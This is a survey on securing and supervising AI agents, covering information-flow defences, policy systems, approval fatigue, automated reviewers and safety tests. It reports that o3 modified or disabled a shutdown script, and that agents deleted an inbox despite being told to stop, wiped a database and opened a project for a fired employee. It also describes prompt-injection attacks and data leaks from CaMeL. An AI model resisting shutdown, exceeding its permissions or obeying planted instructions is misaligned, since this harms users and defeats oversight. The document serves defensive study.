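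The loss of usefulness from label checks is harder to reduce. *SPA* (2026) tests a related design with and without them on AgentDojo. Without the checks, the agent completed 53% of tasks, and writing the plan before reading anything untrusted stopped all but four of 949 attacks. With them, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29% of tasks. The checks rejected about 53% of plans, typically because a plan passed text from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues similarly found that planning first was enough, in principle, to stop 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests. A real attacker would aim at the remaining 47, though, so these results understate the value of the label checks.

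Some of the tasks can't be made safe. If a user asks an agent to find a friend's bank details on the friend's website and send $50, the payment has to depend on untrusted text. Garby and colleagues quote the developers of another system as observing that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A narrow agent avoids more of these conflicts than a general assistant does. The invoice agent, for example, can use a register that the company controls, so it loses less than the benchmark suggests.

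Developers have tried several ways of recovering the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues let the planning model endorse particular values while it writes the program, before it has seen any outside text. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the task told the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so no label could have distinguished the real instructions from the false ones. Asking a person for approval doesn't recover every lost task either. When *Bounded Agents* simulated human approval for calls that needed it, its limits still lowered the paper's measure of usefulness by 8.6 percentage points.

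### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. An agent may therefore do an hour of work before the interpreter refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a map of every route it could take and use a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, to look for violations before the program runs. One of their rules is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

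Under this rule, neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from untrusted text, at any step on any route through the program. If the checker finds a route that breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that route and tries to repair the program. Because the map lets loops run any number of times, the checker may reject some safe programs. The invoice program takes the amount from the order instead of the email, so it could pass this rule, but only if the labels include the exception for looking up suppliers.

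CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The user asked the system to summarise the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first agent read the database, and the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outside address. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their solution sends instructions and data between agents in separate channels, and the interpreter keeps tool results out of the instruction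 channel. On their extended version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separate channels. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent worked in the same way as the one on the job applicants.

Splitting work among agents can also reduce the usefulness lost to tracking. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that adding agents limits how far untrusted labels spread, and that reserving sensitive tools for particular agents reduces this loss. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

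Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the cursor. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do for each screen the agent might meet. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A stranger's instructions could not add a step to the program, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could still lead the agent down a branch that the planner had written for real notices.

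### Progent and rules that change during a task

CaMeL works poorly when the task itself is in an email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The planning model can't write the program because the email hasn't been opened yet. When Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a similar task, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With policies off, this gave an attacker control of all the tools.

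Progent lets an ordinary agent read the email but changes its permissions as the work proceeds. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. For the invoice agent, a rule might be

allow pay when account in [register] and amount ≤ 5000

The software checks every tool call against the list of rules. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

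A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, which Progent assumes is trustworthy. In the example, this policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, so the language model proposes new permissions to read mail and post messages. Another program, an SMT solver, which decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

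A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A rule change that only removes an agent's permissions takes effect at once, and any other change needs approval. When the agent learns Alice's Slack name, a new rule immediately restricts its posts to her. If a message tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't gain permission to send email without approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

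On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of completed tasks. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers ran both tests with an approver that accepted every policy expansion, to represent a careless user, so the guarantee had no effect on these results. The low rates show that these particular attacks seldom fooled the model writing the policies. Denying every expansion gave the best security among the automatic settings, and human review of the policies cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so reviewers need not check every one.

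*SecureClaw* compares the two designs. Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks and CaMeL 29, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent and none against CaMeL. Progent's rules constrain the arguments of a call but do not record where each argument came from. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. A false invoice from a genuine supplier is another attack of this kind.

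### Deriving the rules from possible harms

All these systems enforce only the rules somebody has written, so they don't protect against hazards the rules miss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the rules from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation. Analysts list everyone the system affects and what each of them values, use those values to identify possible losses, and look for behaviour that could cause each loss. They then write requirements to prevent the losses that matter most.

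One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked as intended. An analysis of this case produces two requirements, each of which becomes a rule. The first is that emails about changes must leave out private information, which becomes a data-flow rule that the details of an event are private from anyone not attending it. The second is that the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change, which becomes an ordering rule that an email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

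Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers: flows the software always blocks, steps it requires, steps it allows without asking, and steps that need the user's confirmation. Progent has counterparts to three of these tiers, but no rules that require an agent to act. Failing to act can also cause harm. If the invoice company applied this analysis, it would find that a policy that leaves good invoices unpaid causes a loss, because suppliers value being paid on time. The company might then require the agent to refer every unpaid invoice to the clerk within a day.

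Software that enforces limits on an agent needs information about which data is private and which tools can send it out. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring tools to declare this in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A company can trust such labels more easily on its own tools than on other people's. The researchers checked their design with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the design's rules, Alloy quickly found a way for private data to leak, and with them it found none. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent, so their evidence covers only the design.

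### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the idea of checked rules to AI systems in general. A system counts as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system could affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

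The systems above are small examples. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, the world model is the map of routes through a program with labels on its data, the specification is the list of rules, and the verifier is the model checker. Extending this approach to an agent's effects outside the software raises several difficulties.

The first difficulty is the world model, because a company can describe its payment software exactly but not its suppliers' honesty. The paper's definition allows an incomplete model, provided it has enough detail for the specification and, where possible, overestimates the range of things that could happen. That works for a rule such as "no more than £10,000 a week leaves the company", which holds even if every supplier is a fraud. But under a rule such as "the company never pays a false invoice", assuming that any supplier might lie would block all payments. Overestimating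 the dangers therefore reduces usefulness, as CaMeL's strict policies do, but on a larger scale.

Specifications raise a similar problem because many harms are hard to state precisely. For example, it isn't obvious how to translate "Don't deceive anyone" into a rule about tool calls. Supporters can reply that developers can rule out the worst losses without a complete definition of harm, and that a narrow guarantee about money or data is still useful. This is a good reply for an agent with one job, but a weaker one for a general assistant, whose users may ask for things that nobody considered when writing the specification.

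A checker can examine each program a language model writes before the program runs, and reject any that it can't show to be safe. This doesn't require proving anything about the model itself, which looks hopeless for a model with billions of parameters. Checking the output is the proposal's most convincing answer to the objection that neural networks are too complex to verify, and CaMeL's successors show that it can work for programs that call tools. It has not solved the problem for actions whose effects depend on people, since the checker then needs a model of what people will do.

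A proof can also give false confidence if one of its assumptions is wrong. Its assumptions are at least explicit, so people can check them, but this helps only if someone checks them, and checks again when tools or permissions change.

### What a proof covers

Garby and colleagues have one of the most complete proofs so far. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, to write the program that runs the agent and to prove that secret data can change the distribution of what an observer sees only through runs that fail to finish. The theorem covers every program written in their language, including those the model writes during the task.

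CaMeL has no such theorem, and its developers have called formalising it crucial future work. Garby and colleagues found two ways to leak data from it. First, if a program changes a variable only when a secret has a certain value, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens, so the variable can reveal the secret. Second, CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks data, so whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

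The Lean proof assumes that the developer has labelled each data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. It doesn't cover the code that contacts the language model over the network, and it treats the model as a source of random answers. When the program endorses data, it removes the protection against untrusted data for that data, though secrets remain protected. The two attacks that replaced the payment instructions could therefore succeed without contradicting the theorem.

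A proof of similar scope for the invoice agent could show, under stated assumptions about the bank, the register and the interpreter, that no output of the model can send money to an account that is not on the register. The proof would hold even if an attacker controlled the model completely. It would not show that the agent paid the right supplier, that the goods had arrived or that the price was fair, because it covers only the software around the model, and these depend on the agent's choices within the limits.

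## Human supervision and the cost of checking an agent's work

Enforced limits can stop the invoice agent from paying a stranger, but not from paying a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, so a person has to judge such cases. That person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent as it works, interrupt it, or read the records afterwards. All of these take time, which the agent was mostly meant to save.

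### Levels of autonomy

How much a user supervises an agent depends on the role its designers leave for the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The invoice agent at this level |
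|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Runs the work and calls on the agent for help | The clerk opens each invoice and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares the tasks and can take over at any time | The agent pays routine invoices while the clerk handles disputes |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the week's payments and asks the clerk which suppliers matter most |
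| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages, supplies credentials and signs off consequential actions | The agent pays, and the clerk approves anything over £5,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only shut it down |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from its capabilities. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot.

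The level is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do, which depends on its permissions. It also describes how the agent is meant to be supervised, and users may not supervise it that way. If the clerk approves every request without reading it, the invoice agent is designed for level 4 but in practice runs at level 5.

### What the person must see, and how fast

A person who approves actions in advance can take as long as they like, because the agent waits for the answer, but they need to see what each action would do. For the merchant's invoice, that means seeing the account number next to the one on file, the open order, and whether the bank could recall the payment. Approval prompts often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In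 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes the harness doesn't have the relevant facts either. If the agent at PocketOS had asked for approval to delete the storage volume, the prompt might have shown only the volume's identifier, unless the agent had first looked up what the volume held. People seem to check more closely when they have something concrete to look at. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of agent action. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, less often approved four of the seven kinds without close review. Those four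 included destructive commands and changes to live systems.

Monitoring lets the agent keep working while somebody watches its tool calls and, if the product displays it, its reasoning. The watcher has to recognise that the work is departing from the task, and has a deadline. If T is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm, monitoring succeeds only when

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(stop) < T

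PocketOS lost its database within nine seconds, which left almost no time for anyone to intervene. If an agent deletes 200 emails one after another, an attentive user can save most of them. Monitoring can therefore limit harm that builds up, but it is nearly useless against a single irreversible action.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer (34%) intervened because of a risky or destructive command.

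Supervising agents gets harder as their runs become longer and more numerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a job. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said of these other agents' activity that "you can't really perceive that". The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review each output when several agents work in parallel.

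A person who interrupts an agent needs less information, since one alarming tool call is enough, but the control has to work within seconds and without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A typed instruction to stop only adds text to the model's context, and the model may not follow it. The agent must also be unable to alter the stop control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, modified or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs while solving maths problems. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still modified or disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs. A dependable stop control therefore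 ends the harness's process or cancels the agent's credentials.

Most interruptions are routine. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between one stop and the next. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing context or correct the agent. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can leave work half finished. If the clerk stops the invoice agent partway through thirty payments, somebody has to find out which suppliers it has paid.

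Checking an agent's work afterward requires records of what the model read, each tool call and each result, kept where the agent can't change them. Someone has to read them before any harm becomes permanent. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, so a weekly review of the log would often come too late. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

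Nobody can read every record, and a random sample finds some errors much better than others. If a fraction e of tasks contain an error, the chance that a sample of m tasks includes at least one of them is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − e)^m

If 1% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But if one payment in 1,000 went to a thief, a clerk who checks 100 of them has only a 10% chance of seeing it. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, but it is a poor way to catch a rare and expensive loss.

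### Approval fatigue

People who have to click "approve" many times eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best measurements come from the company's own data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier count by the company found about 93%.

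Most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they will refuse something when they have read it and disagree. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of the people who use the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

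Anthropic also tested attention directly, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong click had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic has an interest in the result, which it published to support replacing manual approval with its own product.

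Independent surveys suggest the same, though they rely on self-reports and their samples don't represent all developers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

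Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Of the 105 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who weren't (43%). This gap persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. More worryingly, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval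 without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, which explains how asking more often can make supervision worse. Let c be the chance that the software refers a dangerous action to a person, and a the chance that the person notices the danger. Then

P(stopped) = c × a

Suppose one system sends its user five requests a day. It refers 80% of dangerous actions to the user, who has time to read the requests and notices 90% of those actions, so together they stop 72%. Another system sends 300 requests a day and refers every dangerous action. If the user's attention falls to the 5% that Anthropic measured in long sessions, only 5% of dangerous actions are stopped. The other values are invented, but the example shows why the number of requests matters as much as the share of dangerous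 actions they cover.

Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of requests. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but total time, including the time to set the rules, was not reliably lower.

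The rules also protected people less. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent acted. The experiment therefore shows that a rule saves attention only if it allows or blocks an action without asking. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Fatigue can't easily explain this, because the people with fewer prompts approved more of the overreach. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why.

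### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can check an agent's actions without tiring. In Anthropic's auto mode, the harness first applies the user's permission rules, then passes each remaining tool call to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

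The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%, and did as well in long sessions as in short ones. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, so the missed commands were also harder for people to spot.

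Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but says it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. Manual review let through 86%. As with more reliable models, users could cancel that advantage by trusting agents with more work, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents run for hours.

The classifier's performance also varies with the test. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in a set that Anthropic assembled. In an outside test, its miss rate was as high as 81%, and 36.8% of the actions fell outside its scope. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

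Evidence from real use is favourable to auto mode but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

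A reviewer that resembles the agent, such as a second copy of the same model, may miss the same things. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will be tempted to have AI check AI anyway, because it costs so little. Anthropic's experiment couldn't test for shared blind spots because the dangerous commands were inserted rather than generated by the agent. Giving the reviewer facts that the agent may have overlooked should help. Anthropic's classifier now receives information on whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work before it judges a command that could expose or erase that work.

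Any reviewer, human or automated, must be able to tell what an agent is doing. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how this ability could decline. In December 2026, the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Checking as labour

Safety and employment are separate questions, but supervision involves both because people have to check agents' work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output.

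Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to pay an invoice by hand and four minutes to check one that an agent has paid. On 1,000 invoices, the agent saves about 167 hours if nobody checks its work, but only 100 hours if the clerk checks all of it. If checking took as long as paying, the agent would save nothing. A company can save more time by checking less, but it will miss more mistakes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts this trade-off into a formula:

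X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v) L_a

The symbols have these meanings:

- L_a is agentic labour, the total amount of work that agents can do. The paper assumes that it grows in proportion to computing power.
- s_v is the verifiable share, the fraction of tasks that meet two conditions. An agent must be able to do the task for less than a person's wage, and a person must be able to check the result for less than the checking is worth.
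- τ (tau) is alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, agents do exactly what people intend, and 1 − τ measures how far they have drifted from that.
- X_A is the harmful output that nobody has verified. Catalini and colleagues call it a "Trojan Horse" externality, because it looks like valid work, uses real resources and fails to do what people wanted. An externality is a cost that falls on others.

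The cost of checking a task depends on the checker's wage and experience and on how long it takes to notice an error. A programmer sees some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was bad. An error by the invoice agent comes to light after a few weeks, when an unpaid merchant complains.

To put numbers in, treat 1 − τ as the chance that a task goes wrong and s_v as the share that somebody actually checks. This simplifies the paper, where s_v is the share that people could afford to check. With τ = 0.9, 1,000 tasks and 60% of them checked, the harmful unchecked output is

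0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 tasks

Now the company triples the agents' work but keeps the same staff, who can still check only 600 tasks. The checked share falls to 20%, and the result is

0.1 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 240 tasks

If agents' work grows from 1,000 tasks to 3,000 and staff still check 600, the number of errors in unchecked tasks rises sixfold, from 40 to 240, even though the agents' error rate stays at 10%. To get back to 40, staff would have to check 2,600 tasks, or the error rate would have to fall to about 1.7%.

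These figures assume that a check always catches the problem. If checkers notice only a fraction q of the bad tasks they look at, the formula becomes

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − q s_v) L_a

If q is the testers' 13.6%, the first example has about 92 bad tasks instead of 40, and if q is the classifier's 89%, it has about 47. This is only a rough illustration, because approving a command is a different job from checking a finished payment, but it shows that a company can pay for 600 checks and get very little safety from them.

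A company that wants to minimise its own costs will check a task when checking costs less than the loss it expects to prevent. If the clerk earns £15 an hour, a four-minute check costs £1. If one payment in 1,000 is misdirected, the expected loss on a £1,840 payment is £1.84, so the payment is worth checking. On a £200 payment the expected loss is 20p, so the company saves money by skipping the check. But if the company can pass three quarters of any loss on to its suppliers, its own expected loss on the £1,840 payment falls to 46p and it stops checking that one too, although the total expected loss is the same. This is why Catalini and colleagues expect unverified agents to be profitable for the firms that use them but harmful overall, and why they recommend liability rules that make firms bear the full cost.

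The model is theoretical, and its alignment term gives a mislabelled file the same weight as a stolen payment, so a company that used it would have to measure severity separately. The mechanism is still persuasive because its only assumption about the world is that agents' output grows faster than people's capacity to check it.

### Fading skills and unclear responsibility

The capacity to check may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which agents take over the routine work that once taught beginners to recognise mistakes. They model the change in experience as

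dS/dt = δ T_e^γ (T_m + σ T_sim)^(1−γ) − d S

S is the stock of human experience, T_e is time spent in education, T_m is time spent on routine work, and T_sim is time spent practising on simulations, which σ discounts for lack of realism. δ is how fast people learn, γ (between 0 and 1) is how much theory matters compared with practice, and d is how fast experience fades. Education and practice multiply each other, so if beginners get no practice of either kind, they gain no experience however long they study, and the existing stock only declines. At an illustrative rate of 5% a year, half would be gone in 14 years. Realistic simulations could replace the lost practice, and the paper suggests that AI could make them much better than ordinary training.

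La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, looked for risks of this kind across many occupations. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write up to five scenarios of what could go wrong with an agent in each task. They prompted the model to consider the agent itself, its interaction with workers, and wider effects. This produced 8,356 scenarios, each with a severity rating and a label for whether the agent assisted a worker or replaced one. Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated samples from their own line of work, giving them an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5.

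Erroneous actions by agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios, and erosion of people's capabilities came second at 21.3%. Of the 1,782 erosion scenarios, 1,420 concerned workers who stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produces. Almost all of them (97%) involved agents that assist people, which many regard as the safer arrangement. In most of the erroneous-action scenarios, too, a person was present and acted on the error. These percentages describe scenarios that a language model wrote when prompted, so they don't show how often workers lose skills. The scenarios are better read as a list of risks that workers recognise. Severity was only "limited" in 79% of the erosion scenarios, which suggests a gradual problem that would seldom appear in incident reports.

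La Malfa and colleagues also include cases in which responsibility is spread so widely that workers can't understand or contest a decision. The invoice agent could easily produce such a case. Suppose it sends £6,200 to the wrong account after the clerk approves the payment, the 300th request that day. The manager decided that one clerk could handle 300 requests, the harness maker left the account number out of the prompt, and the model's developer trained the model that chose the account. The log shows only the clerk's approval, so the clerk is likely to be blamed for a decision they had no realistic chance to make well. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that prompts which users passively click through create an illusion of oversight.

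### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they hand more control to a system, so developers should never hand over all of it. The evidence on supervision gives this argument some support. At level 5 the user can't redirect the agent, errors can compound over many steps, and the off-switch helps only if somebody is watching closely enough to use it.

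Feng and colleagues mention the argument but propose that developers choose the level of autonomy for each use. They allow that level 5 may be reasonable when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, or when the information is so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse. They accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most other cases. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to rule out level 5 altogether or permit it where a mistake can't have effects outside the closed environment.

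The level of supervision can sensibly depend on how easily an action can be reversed. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. If people had to approve only those, they would face over 99% fewer requests than if they approved every call, and could read each one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the answers about what would justify greater autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. However, Anthropic's estimate came from a Claude model that saw only limited context, and actions can be mislabelled. Railway's customers, for example, could easily have labelled a deletion through its API as reversible when it was not.

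More seriously, people don't appear to set an agent's autonomy mainly by task. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers on how much autonomy they gave their agents in each of 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The remaining 70% may include individual choices about particular tasks. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards, and often approved more actions without close review.

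A company therefore can't assume that its staff will adjust supervision to the risk, and would do better to build the levels into the tools. It could let the invoice agent read mail and look up records on its own, hold each payment to a registered account for a day while the clerk reads the list, and require a second person to phone the supplier before any payment to a new account. But if the number of payments triples and the company hires nobody, the held payments will still go out after a day whether or not anyone has looked at them, and the agent will be working at level 5 even though nobody chose that level.

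## Testing agents and arguing that they are safe

A company that checks only some of its agent's payments needs to know in advance how often the agent goes wrong. Testers estimate this by running the agent in a simulation of its workplace and counting unsafe actions. Deciding whether the agent is safe enough for a particular job takes a further argument, which can be wrong even if the count is accurate.

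### How a safety test is built

A safety test for agents needs a simulated environment, a task, a hazard and a judge. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) put agents in a sandbox with a real command line, file system, web browser and chat tool. The agents used local copies of websites such as GitLab, where programmers store code, and a language model played the colleagues and customers. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves.

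In one task, a man the company has just fired asks the agent to open up the settings of a code project so that he can keep working on it. The request itself is unsafe because he no longer has any right to make it, so the agent should refuse. An agent built on GPT-4o instead changed the settings so that anyone could alter the code.

Each run gets two verdicts. A short program checks the environment afterwards to see whether the harm occurred. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, then reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent never reached the hazard, handled it safely, attempted the harmful action or completed it. The program ignores what the agent wrote, so an agent that changed the settings and then refused would still fail. The model judge is there to catch failed attempts, which leave no trace in the environment.

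Later tests distinguish more finely between what an agent says and what it does. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separately score whether an agent accepts an attacker's request, whether the audit records contain evidence of harm, and whether harm occurred in the sandbox. They found that the three scores capture different failures. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) treats "the task was done" and "nothing unauthorized was changed" as separate claims, because an agent can pay the right invoice and also delete the order behind it.

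Language models used as judges make mistakes too. Two experts labelled 100 of Vijayvargiya and colleagues' GPT-4o runs and rated 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated only 36% of the same runs unsafe. GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which the agent never said it would comply with a harmful request but made the tool calls anyway.

The results from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much depends on which tasks the testers count. Four of the seven models were:

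| Model | Never reached the hazard | Unsafe, all tasks | Unsafe, tasks where it reached the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 29.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 34.3% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 32.1% | 62.8% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 41.3% | 72.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 behaved worse than GPT-5 when it reached the hazard, but it looks slightly safer across all tasks because it got stuck before the hazard in almost half of them, for example when it could not log in to a website. A more capable agent reaches more hazards, so its overall rate of unsafe actions can rise even if its judgement improves.

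### Why asking the model is not enough

Many published safety tests consist of asking a model what it would do, which is much less work than observing what it does as an agent. In one, the model reads that it is looking after a child and must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence of how safe agents are. They set out what would have to be true for the answers to predict an agent's behaviour, then review published evidence on whether it is.

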